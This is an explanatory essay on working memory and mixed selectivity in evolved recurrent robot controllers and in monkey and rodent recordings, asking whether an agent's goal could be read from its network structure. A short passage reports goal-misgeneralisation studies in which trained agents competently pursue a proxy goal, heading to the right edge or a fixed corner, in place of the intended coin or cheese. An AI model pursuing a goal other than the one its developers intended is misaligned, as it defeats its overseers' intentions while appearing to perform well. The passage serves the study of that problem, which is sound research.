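# Working memory and mixed selectivity in evolved recurrent controllers, and what they show about reading goals from learned agents

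## Evolved controllers, working memory and what counts as a training signal

A recurrent controller is a neural network that steers an agent, such as a robot or a video game character. Its units feed back on one another, so its state can depend on the past. Engineers usually set the network's connection strengths (weights) by gradient descent, which computes how each weight affects the error, but they can also evolve them. An evolutionary algorithm keeps, recombines and mutates the best-scoring networks in a population, and it needs only a score for each network. Robots evolved in this way have solved mazes where the correct turn depends on something the robot passed a while earlier, and researchers have compared activity in their networks with recordings from rats.

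The comparison depends on two properties. Working memory is information about the recent past that an agent holds briefly and uses to choose an action. Mixed selectivity is the tendency of single neurons to respond to combinations of variables.

### How a recurrent network holds information

Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give the standard form of the network's state update:

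r(t) = f( W r(t−1) + U x(t) + b )

Here r(t) is the list of the units' activities at time t, x(t) is the current input from the sensors, W holds the weights among the units, U holds the weights from the sensors, and b is a constant offset for each unit. The function f is usually a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps every activity between −1 and 1. Another set of weights turns r(t) into an output, such as the speeds of two wheels. Without the term W r(t−1), the network would be a reflex that always produced the same action from the same sensor readings. Neuroscientists often use a continuous-time version, τ dr/dt = −r + f(W r + U x + b), in which each unit moves towards its new value at a rate set by the time constant τ. A unit with a large τ keeps some trace of the past even if no other unit feeds back on it.

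A single unit with activity r(t) = tanh( 2 r(t−1) + x(t) ), where x(t) is the input, can store one bit. If the activity starts at zero, a brief positive input raises it to about 0.96, and it stays there after the input ends because tanh(2 × 0.96) is about 0.96. A brief negative input sends it to about −0.96 in the same way. If the feedback weight is 0.5 instead of 2, the activity roughly halves at every step after the input ends, and the memory soon disappears.

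A state that reproduces itself like this is a fixed point. Larger networks can store memories in other ways. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, describe networks whose activity moves slowly towards a single fixed point that stores nothing, while the path it takes encodes the memory. Such a memory fades if the delay is too long but, perhaps surprisingly, withstands noise in the stimulus much better than a memory stored at fixed points.

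### Three ways of setting the weights

In supervised learning, every input comes with a target output. A loss function measures the gap between the target and the network's output, and gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that shrinks the gap. In a recurrent network, the gradient calculation runs backwards through time and multiplies by the feedback weights once per step, so gradients over long delays tend to vanish or explode.

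In reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation, acts, and gets a numerical reward instead of a target output. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward. The common methods, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), still compute gradients through the network.

Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, used a simple evolutionary algorithm to evolve simulated wheeled robots in a maze with two successive junctions. Their population consisted of 20 genotypes, each a string of bits that coded the weights, offsets and time constants of one network. In each generation, every network steered a robot through 16 trials, and its average score was the genotype's fitness. Each genotype then produced one copy of itself in which every bit had a 2% chance of mutating, and the copies ran their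 own trials. A copy that outscored the worst parent replaced it, and the algorithm discarded the other copies. This process repeated for thousands of generations. Other versions of the algorithm recombine two parents or carry the best genotypes over unchanged, but no version uses information about what happens inside the network.

Evolution strategies are a borderline case. As *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) defines them, they keep one network, try many random perturbations of its weights, and move the weights towards the perturbations that scored well, which amounts to estimating a gradient from the scores. They are also competitive with reinforcement learning. In eight of 18 settings where the task kept changing during training, they balanced learning the new task and keeping the old one significantly better than any reinforcement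 learning method, and no reinforcement learning method came out ahead in any of the 18.

Evolution and reinforcement learning differ less in the information they use than this description may suggest. Nisioti and colleagues used an episode's total reward as the fitness, so both kinds of algorithm worked from the same reward. Whether an experiment requires memory therefore depends mostly on which behavior scores well, and less on the algorithm.

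### Working memory as behaviour

Bizon, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing cognitive aging of working memory and executive function in animal models*, describe working memory as the ability to hold and use information "no longer present in the environment". They distinguish it from reference memory, which holds what stays the same from trial to trial, such as the layout of a maze. A standard test for rodents is delayed alternation in a T-shaped maze, where the rat runs up the stem and enters the left or right arm. On the first trial, both arms contain food. After that, only the arm the rat did not choose last time does. The experimenter makes the rat wait between trials, usually for 10 to 60 seconds. The junction looks the same on every trial, so the right action depends on the rat's previous choice, which it can no longer sense.

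The task's memoryless baseline is the score an agent would get if its choices did not depend on its past. If such an agent goes left with probability p on every trial, it switches arms with probability 2p(1−p), which never exceeds one half. An agent that finds food on 80% of a long run of trials must therefore be carrying information about the last trial across the delay.

A robot that makes the correct turns need not be carrying the information in its network. In Carvalho and Nolfi's maze, two green markers along the first corridor, each on the left or the right, indicated the correct turns at the two junctions. Guessing would find the correct one of the four destinations 25% of the time, but the best robot with a purely reactive network, in which the sensors drove the wheels directly, reached it in 71.7% of trials. The robot moved sideways in response to the markers, and its position in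 the corridor then determined how it turned at both junctions. Carvalho and Nolfi, who call this cognitive offloading, could predict the robot's destination with 84% accuracy from its position and heading shortly before the first junction. The case falls outside the definition of working memory above because the robot's sensors could still detect its distance from the walls at the junction, and that distance reflected the markers. Comparing the score with 25% would have wrongly suggested that the robot had working memory. A safer baseline is the score of a network without internal state in the same maze.

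The best robots with internal state in their networks beat that stricter baseline. The best robot whose units kept part of their own previous activity succeeded in 92.8% of trials, and the best one that also had recurrent connections succeeded in 96.3%. Each was the best of ten runs. Across all the runs, the three kinds of network did not differ significantly, so internal state made near-perfect performance possible but not likely.

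In a better test of where the memory was stored, the experimenters moved the robots into a position that belonged to another destination. Robots without recurrent connections went on to the new position's destination 98% of the time. The best recurrent robot returned to its original course in 60% of cases, which it could do only if its network still held something about the markers. The memory was brief, since recovery fell to 20% when the experimenters also held the robot in place for one second, and no robot recovered after three seconds.

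Animals can also offload memory onto their position or movement. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) trained mice to remember a cue in a virtual T-maze. They fixed each mouse's heading and sideways position in the stem so that it couldn't use either to store the cue. Some mice still ran differently on the treadmill after different cues, but the cue explained their choices better than the running did.

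### What "without explicit training signals" can mean

An explicit training signal is a target, loss term or reward that directly specifies the internal property in question. Experiments vary widely in how close they come to having one, so it helps to rank them from the most explicit signal to the least.

1. A supervised target for the memory. Ghazizadeh and Ching chose a pair of numbers in advance to stand for each stimulus, and trained their networks so that a linear readout of the activity matched those numbers during the delay.
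2. An added term that rewards memory, or that rewards units for specialising. *With a little help from selection pressures* describes robots evolved on a T-maze task with a second objective that rewarded controllers for having a memory, without assuming how they stored it.
3. A fit to neural recordings. As Yang and Wang note, the target output can be the recorded activity of real neurons. If those neurons carry memory signals, training pushes the network to copy them.
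4. A score that penalises repeated visits. The robot that Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, evolved to solve the rats' triple T-maze lost 0.2 points for each repeat.
5. A score for task success only. Carvalho and Nolfi scored a robot by how close it was to the correct destination at the end of the trial.

The two lowest rungs refer to nothing inside the network, so in that sense any memory that evolves there was not requested, but they still select for memory. In the alternation maze, no agent without memory can do better than one half, so selecting for a higher score selects for memory, whether or not anyone intended that when writing the fitness function. A penalty on repeated visits is even closer to an explicit request for memory, since an agent can hardly avoid repeats reliably without some record of where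 it has been. Finding working memory in a controller that succeeds at such a task is therefore a fairly weak discovery.

Even training a network with an explicit target for its memory leaves a lot open about the form of that memory. Ghazizadeh and Ching trained 1,524 networks this way, all on the same task. Of these, 703 stored the stimulus at fixed points, 534 used the slow slide towards an unrelated fixed point, 182 settled into a repeating cycle, and 105 mixed these behaviours. A score for reaching the right arm constrains the form even less, so a regularity in how evolved networks store the past would be more interesting than the fact that they store it.

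Selecting for memory also does not guarantee that it will evolve. *With a little help from selection pressures* hypothesizes that rewarding task completion may fail to reward the intermediate steps that lead to memory, and offers its added objective as a remedy. Carvalho and Nolfi dispute the related view that reactive strategies are a dead end. In their runs, reactive strategies evolved first, and better, partly internal strategies built on them. But when they narrowed the corridors so that robots could no longer use their position to keep track of the markers, memory did not evolve in most runs. The robots always headed for the same destination and succeeded in about a quarter of trials. This gives some support to the hypothesis about unrewarded steps, at least in hard mazes, even if reactive strategies are not the obstacle.

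### Pure and mixed selectivity

The maze of Kira and colleagues also illustrates the main terms for how neurons represent a task. The mouse first passes black or white walls. After a delay it reaches a junction with black on the left and white on the right, or the reverse, and it earns a reward by turning towards the colour it saw first. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable, such as the remembered colour. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to several variables, and its response is the sum of its responses to each. For example, if remembering black adds three spikes per second and seeing black on the left adds four, the two together add seven. A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity also responds to several variables, but its response is not this sum. It might fire only when the mouse both remembers black and sees black on the left. *Using fMRI to examine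 nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes this in statistical terms as an interaction effect.

In this maze, only the two cues together determine the correct turn. Kira and colleagues found neurons in the mouse cortex that mixed the remembered cue with the current one, and these neurons emerged as the animals learned the task.

### Two questions

Does this kind of structure arise in networks that evolution selected only by their score? If it does, could someone identify an agent's goal by reading that structure?

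The second question matters because good behaviour in training usually fits more than one goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that scored well in training competently pursues a different goal in a new setting. They trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as skilfully as before. A second agent, trained in mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner, went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. The reward was correct in both cases, but the two goals had always coincided in training, so pursuing either one earned it.

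Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but only someone who already suspected that the coin's position mattered would think to do this. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show that agents formed orderly preferences that the training objective had not constrained. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, or two in succession, in small mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. Giving each object a single number per agent was enough to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

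A similar problem arises on a smaller scale with a robot that alternates between the arms of a maze. One controller might avoid the arm it last visited, while another might reverse its last turn. Both would earn a perfect score, and they would behave differently only if an experimenter carried the robot into an arm by hand. Telling them apart before such a test would require finding out whether the network's state stores the last arm or the last turn.

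## Theory: why mixed selectivity helps, and when it should appear unasked

How much it means to find mixed neurons in an evolved network depends on what such neurons are good for and how readily they appear without selection. In the virtual maze of Kira and colleagues, a mouse has to combine the colour it remembers with the arrangement of colours at the junction. Let x be 1 if it remembers black and 0 if it remembers white, and let y be 1 if black is on the left and 0 if black is on the right. A neuron's average response in the four possible conditions then has the form

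r = b0 + b1·x + b2·y + b3·x·y

The constant b0 is the response when both variables are 0, b1 and b2 are the separate effects of the memory and the current view, and b3 is the interaction. A neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity if b3 is not zero. The value of b3 is the response when both variables are 1, minus the two responses when only one of them is 1, plus the response when both are 0.

Four coefficients can reproduce any four averages, so the formula assumes nothing about the neuron. The experimenter still has to show that b3 is larger than variation between trials alone would produce. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* describes a typical procedure, which fits each neuron's firing rate with and without an interaction term and compares the fits to classify neurons as pure, linear mixed or nonlinear mixed.

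### Four conditions and sixteen labellings

A linear readout is a downstream unit that multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. It gives each of the four conditions a yes or a no, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings.

| Remembered colour | Black is on the | Correct turn | x | y | x·y | x + y − 2x·y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
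| white | right | left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| white | left | right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| black | right | right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| black | left | left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With two pure neurons, one for x and one for y, the readout can make 14 of the 16 labellings. Two of these give the same answer for every condition, four depend on x alone or y alone, and eight single out one condition from the other three. The missing two are exclusive-or, which is true when x and y differ, and its complement. These are the labellings that pick out the mouse's right and left turns.

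Suppose a linear readout with weights w1 and w2 and threshold θ could compute XOR. It would have to output 1 when only one variable is 1, which requires w1 > θ and w2 > θ, and output 0 when both are 0, which requires θ ≥ 0. Then w1 + w2 > 2θ ≥ θ, so the readout would also output 1 when both are 1, which is wrong. *XOR*, a description of the problem as a benchmark for learning algorithms, credits Minsky and Papert with pointing out that networks with a single layer of trainable weights cannot solve it.

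Adding a third neuron that fires only when x and y are both 1 lets the readout compute exclusive-or, by checking whether x + y − 2x·y exceeds one half. The readout can now make all 16 labellings. With only the two pure neurons, the four conditions lie at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The third neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, so a flat surface can separate any group of the four points from the rest. A linear mixed neuron, such as one that responds with 3x + 4y, would not help, because the readout can already compute that sum from the two pure neurons.

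### Dimensionality

The number of labellings gives a way to measure dimensionality, the number of independent axes needed to place a population's activity patterns across all conditions. If a linear readout can make N labellings, then

d = log₂ N

With c conditions there are 2ᶜ labellings, so d cannot exceed c. The formula is an approximation that suits large sets of conditions. It gives log₂ 14, or about 3.8, for the square and exactly 4 for the raised version, although the square spans only two axes and the raised version only three.

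The advantage of mixing grows quickly with the number of variables. With only pure neurons, a linear readout can produce 104 of the 256 possible labellings for three binary variables (d ≈ 6.7 out of 8). For four variables, it can produce 1,882 of 65,536, which is less than 3% (d ≈ 10.9 out of 16). If the population also contains enough different nonlinear mixed neurons, the readout can produce every labelling.

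The same limit applies inside a recurrent network, since each unit is a readout of the others followed by a squashing function. Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010), in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*, studied networks that store a rule as a stable pattern of activity and respond to stimuli according to it. They found that neurons in such a network must be selective for combinations of stimulus and inner state. This result is the best theoretical reason to expect mixed selectivity in a controller that has to combine memory with current input.

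### What the extra dimensions cost

Suppose the population consists of four neurons, each of which fires in only one of the four conditions. This is an extreme form of conjunctive coding, in which a neuron responds to a particular combination of variables. A readout can produce all 16 labellings from these neurons. But if it learns to report the remembered colour only from trials with black on the left, it learns useful weights for only the two neurons that fire in those trials. Both are silent when black is on the right, so the readout performs at chance. With pure neurons it would transfer perfectly, because the colour neuron responds the same way in both arrangements.

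Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this into a measure. They trained a linear decoder on some conditions, tested it on others, and called its test accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance. They compared this with shattering dimensionality, a relative of d, which is a linear decoder's average accuracy over all the ways of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. Their task for monkeys had eight conditions and therefore 35 such splits. If each condition's activity pattern is random, shattering dimensionality is at its maximum and generalisation is at chance. If the patterns form two tight clusters, one variable generalises very well but the decoder can read little else.

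One measure usually falls as the other rises, but Bernardi and colleagues show that it doesn't have to. A square with one corner pushed slightly out of the plane can score well on both. In the example above, the third neuron could respond with strength ε instead of 1. For any ε between 0 and 1, a decoder that puts its boundary midway between the two conditions it trained on still reports the remembered colour correctly in the other two, and all 16 labellings remain possible. However, a smaller ε makes the exclusive-or readout more sensitive to noise. The readout must give the third neuron a weight of −2/ε, so at ε = 0.1 it multiplies that neuron's noise by 20.

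Random mixing can also amplify noise before it reaches a readout. *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* analysed inputs that pass through random weights to a larger population. It found that this step amplifies variation in the input, and does so more strongly when fewer neurons in the larger population are active.

### Mixing in networks that nobody trained

A unit can become mixed just by applying a squashing function to the sum of its inputs. For example, suppose a unit receives both variables with weights of 1 and responds with tanh(x + y). Its response is 0 when both variables are 0, about 0.76 when only one is 1, and about 0.96 when both are. The interaction is 0.96 − 0.76 − 0.76 + 0 = −0.56, because one input already brings the unit close to its ceiling and the second adds less. Random wiring gives most units a share of several inputs, and the squashing function makes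 those inputs interact.

Rigotti and colleagues found that random connections easily supplied the mixed selectivity their networks needed. On average, solving a task took only about three times as many randomly connected neurons as a purpose-built network would. That number grew only in proportion to the number of events and inner states, as long as each neuron responded to a large share of the events.

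Enel, Procyk and colleagues (2016), in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, tested this idea on a task designed for monkeys. The player finds by trial and error which of four targets brings a reward, then chooses it again for several trials. Their network had 1,000 tanh units, with a 10% chance of a connection between any pair. The weights among these units were random and fixed, and training changed only the weights to the output units. The units still showed nonlinear mixed selectivity, and they mixed past inputs with current ones because activity kept circulating through the recurrent connections after an input ended. Random recurrent wiring can therefore provide some memory without training, but that memory fades and may not last long enough for the task. The network performed more robustly once it had an additional neuron trained to signal whether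 it was searching or repeating.

*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* notes that random networks would need many more neurons than necessary to represent nearly all the variables in full combination. This is compatible with the threefold figure, which concerns the mixtures that one task needs. In *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, Somashekar and Bhalla (2025) used wiring statistics from rat hippocampus and cortex to estimate how often inputs would mix by chance. They calculated that inputs from any given combination of three or four groups of active neurons would meet on a short stretch of dendrite, the branch where a neuron receives its inputs, in at least 10 neurons out of 100,000. But this meeting of inputs would raise a neuron's activity appreciably only if the dendrite responded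 in a strongly nonlinear way and background activity was low.

Mixed selectivity in an evolved network is therefore weak evidence that evolution produced it. The proper control is an unevolved network, such as one from the first generation of an evolutionary run. Because an unevolved controller steers the robot along a different path and receives different inputs, the experimenter should replay the evolved robot's sensor readings into it. The two networks' weights should also be of similar size. If the two weights in the tanh example shrink from 1 to 0.1, the interaction shrinks from −0.56 to about −0.002, so an evolved network could be more mixed than its ancestors only because its weights had grown. Shuffling the evolved weights among the connections would control for that.

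The pattern of mixing is more informative than the number of mixed neurons. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* places each neuron in a space whose axes are its responses to colour, shape and their exclusive-or. It compares a model in which neurons mix the three at random with one in which they have only minimal, structured selectivity. The two models predict different distributions of neurons in that space. For a maze robot, finding more neurons with the particular interaction the task requires than in shuffled networks would be much better evidence of selection than finding mixing in general.

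A disorderly appearance isn't conclusive either. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* points out that head-direction cells respond in strikingly varied ways even though they are organised around a single variable, the direction the animal faces.

### When neurons should specialise

Some neurons are pure even though mixing is easy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) explains this by two constraints on real neurons: firing rates cannot be negative, and activity uses energy. If two independent variables are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, a neuron that responds to the first with weight 0.8 and to the second with weight −0.6 needs a baseline of 1.4 to keep its rate from going below zero. A pure neuron with weight 1 needs a baseline of only 1. Measured as average squared activity, the mixed neuron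 uses 1/3 + 1.4² ≈ 2.29 and the pure one 1/3 + 1² ≈ 1.33, although both vary by the same amount.

Whittington and colleagues proved that, under these constraints, each neuron in the most energy-efficient linear code represents at most one variable. They later corrected a second theorem, for networks that receive only mixtures of the variables, by adding assumptions that include a fixed total size for the readout weights. For nonlinear networks they rely on simulations. In these, the layers near the output specialised, while the earlier layers, which had to undo a nonlinear distortion of the data, stayed mixed.

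Variables need not be independent for neurons to specialise. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that specialisation depends mainly on whether the variables can take their extreme values together. If a neuron adds two variables that can both be −1 at once, it needs a baseline of 2, whose square is 4, while two pure neurons total only 1² + 1² = 2. If one variable is always 0 when the other is at −1 or 1, the sum never falls below −1, so the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1, whose square is less than the pure neurons' total. The variables are uncorrelated in both cases. In one of their tests, removing a single data point from a corner turned a specialised code into a mixed one.

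They also trained recurrent networks to report their position and displacement from a reward in simulated rooms. When at least some rooms had randomly placed rewards, separate neurons coded for position and reward. When every room had its reward in one of two fixed places, the neurons had mixed selectivity for position and reward.

In a maze, some combinations of place and recent history never occur. A robot in the final corridor of a fixed route cannot have just left the start, and it may never approach a given junction from the far side. According to this theory, place and recent history should therefore mix in a maze even if nothing the robot does requires their interaction. The theory gives even less reason to expect specialised neurons in many evolved controllers, because tanh units can have negative activity and a fitness function that rewards only task success does not penalise energy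 use. In Whittington and colleagues' linear simulations, removing any one of the constraints produced mixed neurons.

The energy argument is also incomplete for brains. Dorrell and colleagues assume that the variables can be recovered perfectly, and they list noise as an effect they have yet to study. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* assumes unreliable neurons and favours mixing for its reliability and efficiency. Which code uses less energy probably depends on how noisy the neurons are, and neither result covers a noiseless simulated robot with no energy budget.

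Some apparent mixed selectivity is an error of analysis. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an agent that tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron coded for just one of them. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the neurons for the third had mixed selectivity. The same mistake is possible with evolved robots. In Carvalho and Nolfi's corridor experiment, robots stored the information from the markers in their sideways position, so a neuron that responded only to the distance from the wall could appear to combine place with memory.

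Finally, mixing can be an accident that training preserves. Polysemanticity, the machine-learning term for a neuron responding to several unrelated features, is usually explained by a network having more features to represent than neurons. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that it can also happen when there are more than enough neurons, because random starting weights assign several features to the same neuron by chance and training then strengthens the overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accepts this mechanism for simplified models, notes that it also appears in trained ones, and concludes that the cause cannot be identified from mixed responses alone. Evolution could plausibly preserve such accidents too, since selection would not remove an overlap that doesn't lower the score, but these results come from networks trained in other ways.

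### From success to stored information

The case for expecting memory is much stronger than the case for expecting mixed selectivity. An agent's next action can depend only on chance and the present state of its network, body and surroundings. If the agent reliably scores above the memoryless baseline, its choices depend on earlier events, so at least one of those three must carry information about them.

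In the alternation maze, one bit of memory is enough to raise the best possible score from 50% to 100%. The agent stores the last arm it visited, enters the other one, and overwrites the bit. A score between 50% and 100% puts a lower limit on how much information the agent carries about its last choice. For example, an agent that visits both arms equally often and switches on 80% of trials, whichever arm it last visited, must carry at least 1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the uncertainty of a yes/no outcome with probability p.

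Reliable switching matters particularly with evolution, which can select agents that switched by luck. An agent that chooses arms by tossing a fair coin has about a 0.6% chance of switching on at least 16 of 20 trials. In a population of 1,000 such agents, about six would do so, and an evolutionary algorithm would favour them over the rest. The experimenter should therefore test the winner again on new trials.

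The argument also doesn't specify where the information is. The robots in the corridor kept it in their position. In the alternation maze, the surroundings hold it too, since the food marks the arm the animal didn't choose. A rat that could smell the food from the junction would score 100% without remembering anything.

Even a memory inside the network need not involve mixed neurons. A single tanh unit that sustains its own activity through a feedback weight of 2 can solve alternation if the left arm sends it a brief input of +3 and the right arm −3. Either input overwrites the old value, and at the next junction the robot turns right if the unit is positive and left if it is negative. While the robot waits, the unit's activity depends only on the last arm visited. Another network might flip a stored bit at the start of each trial without using input from the arms. The new bit is the exclusive-or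 of the old bit and the start signal, so this network needs a nonlinear mixed unit.

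## Recordings of mixed selectivity in monkeys and rodents

The fullest test of nonlinear mixed selectivity in animals used two monkeys trained to remember pairs of objects. In 2013, researchers in Stefano Fusi's laboratory analysed recordings of 237 neurons from the monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. On each trial, the monkey saw one of four objects, waited, saw one of the other three, and waited again. In some blocks of trials, it then had to recognise the sequence when it reappeared. In others, it had to recall the sequence by looking at the two objects in the right order. The four first objects, three second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

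Many of the neurons responded to combinations of object, order and task. One fired when object C came first, but more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly when A or D came second, but only in recall blocks and only if C had come first.

### Information that single-neuron averages miss

Neuroscientists usually call a neuron selective for a variable if its average response changes with that variable. To find out how much information the neurons carried beyond this "classical" selectivity, the researchers removed it. For task type, they added noise to each neuron's responses until its average was the same across all recognition conditions as across all recall conditions, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. Then they tried to decode the task from the whole population.

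A simplified case with two objects, A and B, shows why this can work. Suppose one neuron fires for A in either task, and a second fires for A in recognition and for B in recall. Neither neuron's average firing across the two objects depends on the task. But the task is recognition if both neurons fire or neither does, and recall if only one fires.

Before the removal, decoding accuracy for each of the three variables peaked near 100%. Afterwards, a decoder could still recover all three. Accuracy for task type started at chance and rose during the trial, as the monkey had more objects to remember. It was higher still when the researchers enlarged the population to 1,000 neurons by resampling, which creates new neurons from recorded ones by swapping the object labels.

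The researchers measured dimensionality by estimating how many of the 2²⁴ possible yes/no labellings of the conditions a linear readout could produce. During the second delay, the estimate rose with the number of neurons, including resampled ones, and levelled off near the maximum of 24 (almost 17 million labellings). Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise gave fewer than 8 (fewer than 256 labellings). Neurons that each responded to a single condition could also have produced 24 dimensions, but the researchers checked that such neurons contributed little.

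### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

The error trials matter most because high dimensionality could be a by-product of random wiring that the monkey never uses. The monkeys made enough errors only in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, and 121 neurons had enough error trials to analyse. Dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could identify both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys' mistakes didn't come from forgetting the objects.

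The researchers then split each neuron's response into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. Dimensionality still differed between correct and error trials after they subtracted the linear part, but the difference was negligible after they subtracted the nonlinear part. Differences in the number of trials, average firing rate or variability did not explain the result.

This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing accompanies correct performance, but it doesn't establish that mixing causes it. The researchers suggested that signals unrelated to the task might disturb the nonlinear responses on some trials. Such a signal, from a lapse of attention for example, could also cause the mistake without acting through those responses. To tell which explanation is right, experimenters would have to change the mixed responses directly and observe the monkey's behavior.

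Later recordings from monkeys extend the finding to other combinations of variables. Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, trained two macaques on three tasks and recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal region involved in attention and eye movements. They tested each recording channel for an interaction between the task and the position of a cue, and report that the two were nonlinearly mixed. Most of their analysis used channels that pick up several neurons at once. Adding up neurons that each respond only to the task or only to the cue position would produce linear mixing but no interaction, so such neurons alone would not explain the result.

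The order of the tasks is a bigger concern. The monkeys did each task in a separate block, and the memory task always came last because they refused to return to the others after it. If responses to position weakened as a session went on, the analysis would show an interaction between position and task even if the task had no effect. This is less of a concern for the two-object experiment because it alternated between its tasks.

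### Rats finding their way

Rodent experiments are closer to the case of a maze robot, but their tests of mixing are often weaker. The largest set of recordings here comes from *Task-dependent mixed selectivity in the subiculum* (Ledergerber, Battistin and colleagues, 2021), which compared 325 neurons in CA1 with 421 in the subiculum, recorded from eight rats. Both areas belong to the hippocampal formation, a group of brain areas important for memory and navigation. CA1 is known for place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The subiculum receives much of CA1's output and passes signals on to many other areas.

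All eight rats did a navigation task in a square box 1.5 metres wide. Chocolate oat milk appeared alternately in a fixed "home" well and in a randomly chosen one, so the rat had to search for every second reward and could run straight to the others. Five of the rats also foraged for scattered biscuit crumbs in the same box.

The experimenters modelled each neuron's firing rate as

rate = exp( a(position) + b(head direction) + c(speed) + … )

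where a, b and c are tuning curves fitted to the data, and the remaining terms account for a brain rhythm and for the activity of nearby neurons. They added one variable at a time and kept it only if the larger model predicted held-out data significantly better. The model needed all three navigational variables for 53.7% of neurons in the subiculum and 46.5% in CA1.

These percentages count any detectable effect, however small, which makes the two regions look similar. So Ledergerber and colleagues also measured how much the prediction worsened without each variable, scaled these losses for each neuron, and multiplied the three together. This mixed selectivity score averaged 0.0058 in the subiculum and 0.00038 in CA1, a fifteenfold difference (p < 10⁻⁸). Position dominated in CA1, even in neurons that responded detectably to all three variables. The subiculum's average is also small compared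 with the score of (1/√3)³ ≈ 0.19 that a neuron would get if it were driven equally by the three variables and by nothing else.

Mixing in the subiculum increased when the rats had to navigate. The share of neurons that needed all three variables rose from 39.4% during foraging to 55.9% in the navigation task, and the average score roughly doubled, from 0.0013 to 0.0028 (p = 0.00018). CA1's score did not change significantly.

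Decoders also recovered position, direction and speed more accurately from the subiculum than from an equal number of CA1 neurons, at least in populations of more than 100. They were more accurate in the navigation task than during foraging, but mixing can't be the whole reason, since accuracy improved in CA1 as well. The rats' paths also differed between the tasks. A rat's position gave 1.25 bits of information about its head direction in the navigation task, against 0.58 bits during foraging, so each variable was easier to infer from the other during navigation. These restricted combinations of position and direction might also explain some of the extra mixing. According to the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, neurons should mix variables more when some of the variables' extreme values never occur together.

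The model has no interaction term, so it can't separate linear from nonlinear mixing. Suppose that a neuron normally fires at 2 spikes per second, and that its rate doubles in one corner and triples when the rat faces north. The model predicts 12 spikes per second when the rat faces north in that corner. In raw firing rates the interaction is 12 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 4, but in log firing rates it is zero. The same is true of every neuron that the model describes with two variables: it has an interaction in raw rates and none in log rates. Ledergerber and colleagues interpret the subiculum's code as mainly linear mixing. Their results are strong evidence that single neurons carry several navigational variables, but they provide only weak evidence about nonlinear mixed selectivity.

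### Interactions in mazes

Rats alternating between the arms of a T-maze provide a more direct test. *Complementary Roles of Hippocampus and Medial Entorhinal Cortex in Episodic Memory* reports an analysis that divides the maze into segments and tests whether the effect of segment on a neuron's firing depends on whether the rat turns left or right on that trial. This interaction between place and route is one way to detect splitter cells, which fire differently on the same stretch of maze depending on the route. For one hippocampal neuron that fired more on left-turn trials, the interaction was significant (F = 2.58, p < 0.02), but the effect of segment alone was far larger (F = 91.05). Ignoring variance due to other effects, these figures imply that segment accounted for about 57% of the variation in firing and the interaction for about 4%. The same calculation gives about 62% and 7% for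 a second neuron, which fired more on right-turn trials. These are only two example cells, but they show that a statistically clear interaction can account for little of the variation in a neuron's firing.

Olson and colleagues (2017) recorded from rats in the triple T-maze, which Zou and colleagues later gave to their robot. They found neurons in the subiculum that signal the axis of travel, for example by firing when the rat runs north or south but not when it runs east or west. A neuron that signals only the axis has pure selectivity for direction, even though its response looks unusual. But Ledergerber and colleagues note that the strength of this tuning depended on the animal's behaviour, which is evidence of mixed selectivity because the effect of direction depends on a second variable.

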